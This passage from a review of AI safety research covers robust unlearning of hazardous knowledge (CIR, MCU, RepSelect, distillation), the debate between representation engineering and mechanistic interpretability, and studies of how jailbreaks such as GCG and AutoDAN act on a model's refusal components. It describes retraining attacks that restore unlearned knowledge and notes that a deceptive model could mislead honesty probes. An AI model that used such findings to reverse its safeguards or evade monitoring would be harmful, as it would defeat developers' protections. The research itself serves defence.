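Suppose a module's original output is (10, 1), where the first coordinate is dominant and shared with other facts, and the second is specific to the fact being unlearned. Training can bring the ordinary MLP breaking loss to zero by moving the output to (−0.1, 1), because its dot product with the original output is −1 + 1 = 0. This leaves the second coordinate unchanged. If the first coordinate is removed before the loss is computed, the loss at (−0.1, 1) is still 1, and training can reduce it only by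 changing the second coordinate. An output of (10, 0) would bring this new loss to zero while keeping the shared coordinate.

### CIR in other hands

Xiao and colleagues tested CIR and MCU separately and together. They did not develop CIR, so their work is an independent check on it. They used Deeb and Roger's retraining test, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the model towards weights that small changes do not easily disrupt.

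The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The first row shows the original model, without unlearning or retraining. The MMLU scores are from the cybersecurity experiment.

| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after retraining | Biology, after retraining | Historical dates, after retraining |
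|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | – | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
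| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

CIR makes unlearning harder to reverse, but how much depends on the loss and the material. With the MLP breaking loss, it lowered accuracy after retraining on all three subjects and left MMLU almost unchanged. Its effect on RMU was small for the two hazardous subjects and large for dates.

However, the gain is far smaller than thirtyfold. On cybersecurity questions, the MLP breaking model ended up 1.8 points below the original after retraining, while the CIR model was 20.4 points below, 11 times as much. The factor is about 7 for biology and 1.7 for dates. With RMU, it ranges from 1.2 to 8.

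These ratios aren't directly comparable with Sondej and Yang's. Sondej and Yang's best baseline was circuit breakers, which Xiao and colleagues did not test. The stopping rules also differed. Xiao and colleagues chose a limit for each method that brought accuracy close to guessing. This let the MLP breaking model's loss on Wikipedia text rise by 13%, compared with 0.1% when they added CIR. Any such ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If MLP breaking had lowered accuracy by 0.7 points instead of 1.8, the same CIR result would have looked like a 29-fold gain. The accuracy after retraining is more informative than the ratio.

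The original CIR results also come from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Xiao and colleagues used the same model and WMDP questions for their main tests, but also tried Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. After CIR and retraining, these two models scored 30.3% and 41.7% on cybersecurity. Adding MCU lowered the scores to 24.3% and 36.4%. CIR therefore seems to work in other model families, but neither paper reports tests on a model much larger than these.

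MCU's contribution is smaller and less certain. Without CIR, it lowered the MLP breaking model's accuracy after retraining by only 1.3 to 3.8 points. Such a small effect is surprising if the choice of components makes unlearning last. One possible reason is that CIR filters both the gradient at a module's output and the incoming activation a, while MCU changes only the gradient, so its weight change can still affect other facts with similar activations.

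MCU combined with CIR did better. The advantage held when the researchers compared models that had forgotten about equally well before retraining, with 32.6% against 38.9% on cybersecurity. A further check supports their explanation. Removing the dominant components from the loss gave 31.6%, while removing 32 middle components or 32 random directions gave about 37%, no better than CIR alone.

SAM lowered cybersecurity accuracy further than MCU did, to 28.5%, but did worse than MCU on the other two subjects. MCU's biology result also depends on how many directions are removed. Removing two instead of eight raised accuracy after retraining from 26.4% to 36.7%, which is worse than using CIR alone. The results have no error bars, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

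Deeb and Roger noted that a method could pass the retraining test by hiding each fact separately instead of removing it. CIR and MCU are unusually well suited to passing this way because they are designed to target whatever the facts don't share.

The distinction might not matter to an attacker who knows some hazardous facts and wants to recover others by retraining, but it would matter if another technique could bring the hidden facts back. Xiao and colleagues tried training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations, and accuracy on cybersecurity reached only 28.7% with CIR and MCU. However, this attack requires the original model, and someone who had that would have no reason to attack the unlearned one. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision and can revive suppressed knowledge, to future work.

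A narrow change may also miss the same fact in another form. In the capital-city example, even an unfiltered update in English affected the German sentence only 54% as strongly, the Russian 16% and the Portuguese 4%. Sondej and Yang conclude that developers would have to unlearn facts in several languages. Developers would also need far more than a few hundred facts to cover hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the existing forget sets are mostly harmless text.

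### From facts to tendencies

CIR's assumption that common representations are irrelevant makes sense for facts, but much less for a tendency such as flattery, where a developer may want to remove what the forget texts have in common. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) adapted the approach in *RepSelect* and tested it on abusive answers about animals, sycophancy and three kinds of factual knowledge.

RepSelect first trains a temporary adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour, because a model that normally suppresses a tendency may not produce the relevant activations. It then computes one update from the whole forget set and finds its 512 strongest components. It reduces each component in proportion to its strength rather than deleting it, so one that is 50 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps 2% of its original size. The harmless texts closely match the harmful ones, often sharing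 the same prompt, which helps to separate the behaviour from its context.

The researchers also compared where different kinds of training change the weights. Within the components they analysed, 34% of the change from an attacker's retraining fell along the top 50 components. The share was 33% to 41% for existing unlearning methods, but only about 6% for RepSelect. This supports the idea that retraining can easily reverse ordinary unlearning because both act on the same components.

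RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers after retraining more than any of five other methods in all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets. The improvement ranged from 4 to 40 times, with a median of 10. This comparison is fairer than CIR's because every method had the same limit on disruption. The other methods included RMU but not circuit breakers. The improvement factors are again ratios with small denominators.

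The results were much stronger for facts than for tendencies. On Llama 3.1 8B, retraining raised the average probability of the tokens in the correct biology answers from 1.7% to 3.3%, and in abusive answers about animals from 12.8% to 17.8%. The researchers put the lasting reduction in abusive answers at about 13% per token and point out that this compounds. Over 50 tokens, the probability of the whole answer would fall to about 0.1% of its original value (0.87⁵⁰).

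That calculation covers only one answer. An attacker who wants abusive text will accept any of a huge number of wordings, and their combined probability could fall far less than the probability of that one answer. The experiment therefore shows that retraining doesn't fully restore the model's tendency to produce abusive text, but it doesn't show that the retrained model would rarely produce it.

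To target RepSelect specifically, Sondej and colleagues also tried an attack that confined retraining to the components the method changes. It recovered less than ordinary retraining in every case, so knowing how the method works gave this attacker no advantage. Because the attack was weaker than the standard one, it is little evidence of what a better-designed attack could achieve.

### Training a fresh model

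All these methods start from a model that contains the hazardous knowledge and try to change the right part of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether retraining could still restore the knowledge if such a model's outputs were perfect.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the first to copy the second's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when the task to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

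The difference must lie in the starting weights, because both copies learned from the same outputs. This is a problem for any method that judges unlearning by a model's answers. It also suggests distillation as a remedy. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If a developer first suppresses the unwanted ability in the teacher, the student has little chance to learn it from the teacher's outputs.

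This worked with three ways of suppressing the ability, including RMU. In some cases, the student relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the student depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly. A teacher trained to spread its probability evenly over possible answers kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and got only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems right, and its student was harder to retrain.

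Starting from random weights means repeating most of the original training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, then use distillation to repair the model. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the original to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight, and the experiments likewise found that α mattered much more than β. Higher values of α made the unlearning more robust but required more training to restore the model's other abilities.

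At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. Developers also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires them to classify all of it. However, these results come from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters. The unlearned abilities were also easy to separate from the rest of the training data, whereas hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology much more than Korean does with English.

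The results on WMDP were weaker for Gemma 2 2B. UNDO made both RMU and the other unlearning method it was paired with harder to reverse, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 points. UNDO's trade-off between robustness and general ability was no better than that of competing methods.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They were limited to 300 million tokens of distillation, or 0.015% of the amount used to train Gemma originally. In the smaller experiments, an α of 0.6 had required about 20% to 35% of the original training data. With the same α and so little training, Gemma's MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. They therefore used an α of 0.25, which left much more of the original model in place. More training might solve the problem, but they did not test this.

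Sondej and colleagues estimate that distilling into a fresh model costs on the order of the original training, while a RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes. Selective unlearning is therefore more practical for a developer who wants to remove a limited set of facts from a finished model. Distillation makes more sense for a company that already uses it to produce smaller, cheaper models, because the company would pay for that training anyway and unlearning the teacher first would add little to the cost.

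## Why do some researchers prefer to analyse and control models at the level of representations?

Researchers who favour representations argue that a large model has too many interacting parts to explain one at a time, and that methods which work on its activations already make models safer. The evidence is better for controlling models this way than for analysing them, because RMU and circuit breakers change what models write without explaining how the models work.

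The main alternative is mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes it as a bottom-up approach that studies features, neurons, layers and connections. It aims to specify a network's whole computation, possibly as explicitly as a computer program. The paper classes representation engineering as a top-down approach, which starts from high-level concepts.

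### The argument for starting at the top

Dan Hendrycks, who worked on both representation engineering and circuit breakers, argued for the top-down approach with Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers.

1. Large AI models are complex systems. They have huge numbers of parts joined by weak, non-linear connections, and some of their properties appear only in the whole.
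2. Scientists usually study complex systems through large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. More than a decade of research on neurons and circuits has produced almost nothing of practical use.
4. Representation engineering has already made models unlearn dual-use knowledge, answer more honestly and resist adversarial attacks.
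5. Funders and researchers should therefore put less into mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it will not work out, while developers engineer safety at the level of representations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the second premise by pointing out that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can only work with an explanation of about a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation also leaves out edge cases, where the risks often are.

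This assumes that an explanation has to cover the whole model, but an explanation of why the model refused one request could be much shorter. The point about edge cases also applies to representation engineering, which may summarise honesty as a single direction. Wehner and colleagues report that even when steering along a direction works on average, it moves the model the wrong way on some inputs.

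The essay also argues that individual parts must offer less insight than their organisation, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. Zou and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that such findings are incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The residual stream helps to explain the findings, because removing one layer leaves everything the other layers add. But a model might also behave much the same without a layer because another layer does the same job, and researchers would need to study the layers individually to discover that.

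### How bad is the record?

Hendrycks and Hiscott base their third premise on five examples:

- Feature visualisations are images that show what activates a particular neuron in an image classifier. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and many of the images are hard to interpret.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision. In a 2020 study, the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
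- In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. These components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
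- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Google DeepMind gave this work lower priority in March 2025, after SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

These are real problems, but the list covers several kinds of research. In a 2023 paper co-written with Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues treated saliency maps and feature visualisation as separate approaches from mechanistic interpretability. SAEs are harder to classify. Bereska and Gavves discuss them as a mechanistic tool, but SAEs are used to look for directions in activations, and Wehner and colleagues include this kind of feature learning among the methods of representation engineering. The remaining examples, the BERT neuron and the Chinchilla components, are too few to judge the whole field by.

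Wehner and colleagues see no clear line between the two approaches in practice, so how much credit each deserves depends partly on who draws the line. Andy Zou, the lead researcher on representation engineering and circuit breakers, defines representation engineering very broadly in his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* (2024). He counts weights as well as activations as representations, and reading, probing and control as engineering. Much mechanistic research would also fit this definition.

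### Zou's emphasis on real systems

Zou argues more from practical use than from the nature of complex systems. Researchers on adversarial attacks have a saying that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much, and he thinks the same is true of interpretability. Finding rules inside small models is interesting, but in his view it has had little effect on how people monitor and control current systems.

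Zou makes a theoretical comparison with the ideal gas law. The particles of a gas move chaotically, yet a short equation relating pressure, volume and temperature is enough to predict its state, and Zou hopes to find similar rules for neural networks. However, the gas law works because the movements of a vast number of particles average out. Someone attempting a jailbreak searches for the unusual input on which the normal pattern fails, so a rule that describes nearly all prompts correctly could still be wrong about the ones that matter most for security.

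As evidence, Zou cited a public jailbreaking competition run by Gray Swan AI. He said that participants had jailbroken all the other models within about an hour, while some versions of Cygnet had resisted attacks for a month. One version produced some harmful text, which he described as borderline.

Cygnet did much better here than in the 2024 multi-turn study, where red teamers jailbroke it on most requests, but the models, rules and standards of success may have differed. Gray Swan both developed Cygnet and ran the competition. Circuit breakers may not be the only reason the model resisted attacks. Zou acknowledged that someone with access to the weights could probably still break the model, for instance by fine-tuning it.

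Google's use of activation probes in Gemini is stronger evidence that work on representations can be useful in real systems. But the probes only read activations, so they don't support the claim that developers should control models by changing their activations.

### The case for keeping both

The proposal to cut back on mechanistic research goes further than the original case for representation engineering. In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared representation engineering to biology and mechanistic research to chemistry. They argued that representations deserve study in their own right, just as biology is not merely applied chemistry, but they wanted research from both directions, with "staircases" to connect them. Zou repeated in his talk that combining the approaches could be interesting.

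Hendrycks and Hiscott report that in April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a greater focus on mechanistic research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They reply that his comparison supports their side, since an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

*SAE vs. RepE*, an online discussion of the essay, opens with a post that suggests SAEs and representation engineering could both be useful. The post mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one SAE feature. Another example comes from Anthropic's research on how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers could change the answer by replacing the model's features for Texas with features for another place.

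A participant who supports further SAE research was less impressed by this second example. To replace Texas with China, the researchers multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. If the features had separated the concepts cleanly, multiplying the Texas features by 0 should have been enough. The negative multiplier may also have pushed the model away from the answer "Austin", making the result look cleaner than it was.

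This participant also noted that SAEs trained from different random starting points don't find the same features. They still hoped for a method that would find all of a model's features without being told what to look for, which contrasting prompts cannot do. In the meantime, they recommended comparing SAEs with strong baselines on specific problems, which they found more interesting than applying SAEs to yet another model. Assogba and colleagues have since proposed using SAEs to defend against jailbreaks.

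### An earlier kind of circuit breaking

Before Zou and colleagues used the term "circuit breaking" for a change in representations, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) had tried to break circuits more literally. In *Circuit Breaking*, they reduced toxic language in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, by cutting a few of the connections between its components.

1. They described the model as a network of 158 nodes, consisting of the input, the output, the MLP modules and the attention heads (the separate units that make up each layer's attention). Each component reads the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so they could treat each of these contributions as a separate connection. This gave 11,611 connections.
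2. They gave each connection a strength w between 0 and 1. If v is what the sending component actually produces and μ is a fixed substitute, the receiving component gets wv + (1 − w)μ. The substitute was zero in one version and the sender's average output in another.
3. They trained the strengths to keep the loss low on ordinary web text and raise it on toxic forum posts, while cutting as few connections as possible.
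4. They rounded each strength to 0 or 1 and ran the model without the connections at 0.

The version that substitutes zeros cut 12 connections, and the version that substitutes averages cut 84. The table compares both with a model fine-tuned for the same goals of low loss on ordinary text and high loss on toxic text. A classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the worst prompts are those for which the original model's response scored above 0.9.

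| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

Cutting connections reduced toxicity only partly, while fine-tuning almost eliminated it. But fine-tuning also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text after a toxic passage, a problem that cutting connections avoided. RMU and circuit breakers can cause similar trouble later in a conversation.

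The 2024 circuit-breaker paper by Zou and colleagues covers this approach in one sentence, which says that bottom-up attempts to eliminate harmful circuits "have proven insufficient" and cites only the GPT-2 experiment. The paper's own tests did not include such a method. The judgement is fair if it refers to the toxicity that remained. However, the experiment used a small model without refusal training and did not test jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence of how well the same idea would work on Llama 3.

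It is also an odd example of a bottom-up method failing, because an optimiser chose the connections and the researchers did not need to understand the circuit they belonged to. Li, Davies and Nadeau distinguish their aim from identifying single features or complete circuits. Their method resembles RR, which also uses optimisation to find a change that disrupts unwanted text. The main difference is that their optimiser can only remove connections, while RR's can move activations in thousands of dimensions.

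### What successful control reveals

RMU is the clearest evidence that researchers can control a model's representations without understanding them. An earlier form of the method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), used control vectors meant to make the model act like a novice rather than an expert, but RMU works with a random vector. Zou and colleagues call a random vector "neither necessary nor optimal" for circuit breaking, but the RR loss they preferred doesn't identify a concept of harm either.

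Both methods show that the later layers depend on the original activations to produce the unwanted answer. This is expected, because everything the later layers receive about the input passes through the activations at the chosen layer, so scrambling those activations would disrupt almost any ability.

Methods that steer along a concept vector offer better evidence, because the vector is a specific guess about how the model represents something. In 2023, Zou and colleagues wrote that reading methods which also allow effective control "can be trusted to a greater extent", since control provides causal evidence. They proposed four kinds of experiment:

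- Correlation tests whether the activity along a direction predicts the concept, including on unfamiliar data.
- Manipulation tests whether strengthening or suppressing this activity changes the model's behaviour.
- Termination removes the activity to see whether the behaviour needs it.
- Recovery removes the concept completely, then restores only the identified activity to see whether that is enough to bring the behaviour back.

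They mostly ran correlation and manipulation experiments. A direction that passes both tests has some causal effect, but it need not be the model's only representation of the concept, or even its main one. Wehner and colleagues cite research that found 800 orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. Another study found 200 independent vectors that made a model treat a request as harmless. If hundreds of directions produce the same behaviour, finding one doesn't show which of them the model normally uses.

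A successful edit can also mislead researchers about where a model represents a concept. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined a method that edits attention heads thought to represent truthfulness. With the method's own simple edit, the chosen heads looked very different from randomly selected ones. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The best edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model on preferred answers, but edits at 16 random heads were often just as effective. The chosen heads had seemed especially important only because the original edit was poor.

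*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raises a similar problem for bottom-up research. Many researchers check that they have found the right component by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A successful edit doesn't establish that the component was necessary, or that editing another would have worked less well. Control is therefore weak evidence of understanding in both approaches, even though Hendrycks and Hiscott cite practical success in favour of only one.

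Mistaking one concept for another matters most when the concept is honesty and the model may be deceptive. Wehner and colleagues note that instructing a deceptive model to be honest might activate a representation of "the human wants me to be honest" instead of an intention to be honest. A vector extracted from such prompts could look convincing in tests and still represent the wrong concept. Researchers can't simply check which concept they have found, because there is no independent record of what the model's activations mean.

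### How far the successes go

The practical successes that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite are real, but they depend on the attacker. Brief retraining undid much of the unlearning, and people often jailbroke the RR model through ordinary conversation. Researchers had reported both failures in 2024, before the essay appeared. A more accurate fourth premise would be that representation engineering has made some attacks harder. That justifies continuing the research, but it is a weak reason to give up on the alternatives.

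The essay also judges the two approaches by different standards. It criticises the Chinchilla research because the components performed worse after a small change in the task's format, but steering vectors can have the same weakness. Wehner and colleagues report that the vectors become less effective when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, differs between training and testing. Zou was more optimistic in his talk, saying that control learned from about 128 examples in a narrow format generalises quite well to new settings. Both could be true for different concepts, since independent researchers often find concepts they can't steer at all.

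The survey describes several other weaknesses of representation engineering:

- Steering several concepts at once makes each intervention less effective and does more damage to the model's general abilities.
- Preliminary evidence suggests that vectors found using short answers don't steer long ones effectively, and researchers have few results for conversations with several turns.
- Small changes in settings, such as the strength of an intervention, can make performance much worse.
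- Vectors often affect related concepts too. In one study, making a model more aware of gender increased its bias about age.

Most of these findings concern steering with vectors, so they don't apply directly to RMU or RR. They are more relevant to the broader proposal to specify a safety objective and then engineer it into a model's representations.

In the papers that Wehner and colleagues reviewed, representation engineering controlled behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning in about seven out of ten comparisons. This probably overstates its advantage, because most comparisons come from papers that propose a new representation engineering method. In AxBench, a more thorough comparison of several methods, prompting was better at steering models towards specific content.

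### Using both levels

Some of the best progress on unlearning has combined research on individual components with research on whole representations. Sondej and Yang applied their MLP breaking loss to MLP modules because earlier component-level work had suggested that these modules store facts. They then used patterns across whole activations to decide what the update should leave unchanged. Their success is only weak evidence that the facts are stored in those modules, but it shows that component-level work can help researchers find useful places to intervene even if its explanations are incomplete.

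*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same combination to jailbreaks. It studied seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models, starting with representations and using them to find individual components.

First, they trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy approached 99% from around the tenth layer. They then used the logit lens to convert each probe's direction into words. Two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" at the other. The third was slightly more accurate, but most of its words were meaningless.

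They then used such a pair of words to score every attention head and MLP module. Each component's score is the amount it adds to the logit of the refusal word minus the amount it adds to the logit of the affirmative word. For example, a component that adds 2 to the logit of "Sorry" and 0.5 to that of "Sure" scores 1.5. Only a few components had a large effect. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusals, and one in layer 26 contributed most to affirmative answers.

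The table shows how active these two heads were on different prompts. Activity is scaled separately for each head, so that 1 is the affirmation head's average on harmless prompts and the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests.

| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful, no jailbreak | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
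| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (altered jailbreak templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN (automatically written prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He et al. conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation, but their figures support a weaker claim. DeepInception did both, but GCG left the refusal head fully active, and AutoDAN hardly changed the affirmation head. A probe that gives only a harmfulness score would not reveal these differences, so looking at components adds information.

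Results at the two levels also partly agreed. Jailbreaks that shifted the heads more towards affirmation tended to score as safer on the probe, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some agreement was likely because the researchers had used the probe's direction to choose the words that identified the heads. Even the highest correlation leaves over a third of the variation unexplained.

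Some of the remaining variation came from answers that began with a refusal and then complied anyway. For the same shift in the heads, the prompts that led to these answers scored as more harmful on the probe than prompts that got an immediate answer. He et al. argue that neither kind of analysis could fully explain such cases alone. They also warn that an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model relies on the same distinction when it refuses. The score for each component measures only what the component adds directly to the output, so it can miss early components that act through later ones.

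They suggest defending models with a detector that monitors both the probe and the heads, and with training that changes only the components involved in refusal. They tested neither idea, and studied only single-message jailbreaks. It is therefore unclear whether a detector that also monitored the heads would catch attacks that a much simpler probe misses.

*NeuroBreak* (2025), a visual tool for experts, also starts with probes, but uses their harmfulness vectors to trace jailbreaks to individual neurons. Its developers tested their findings with a targeted fine-tuning experiment and report that it confirmed the findings' value for defence. This answers Hendrycks and Hiscott more directly, since their main complaint is that research on neurons has had no practical benefit.
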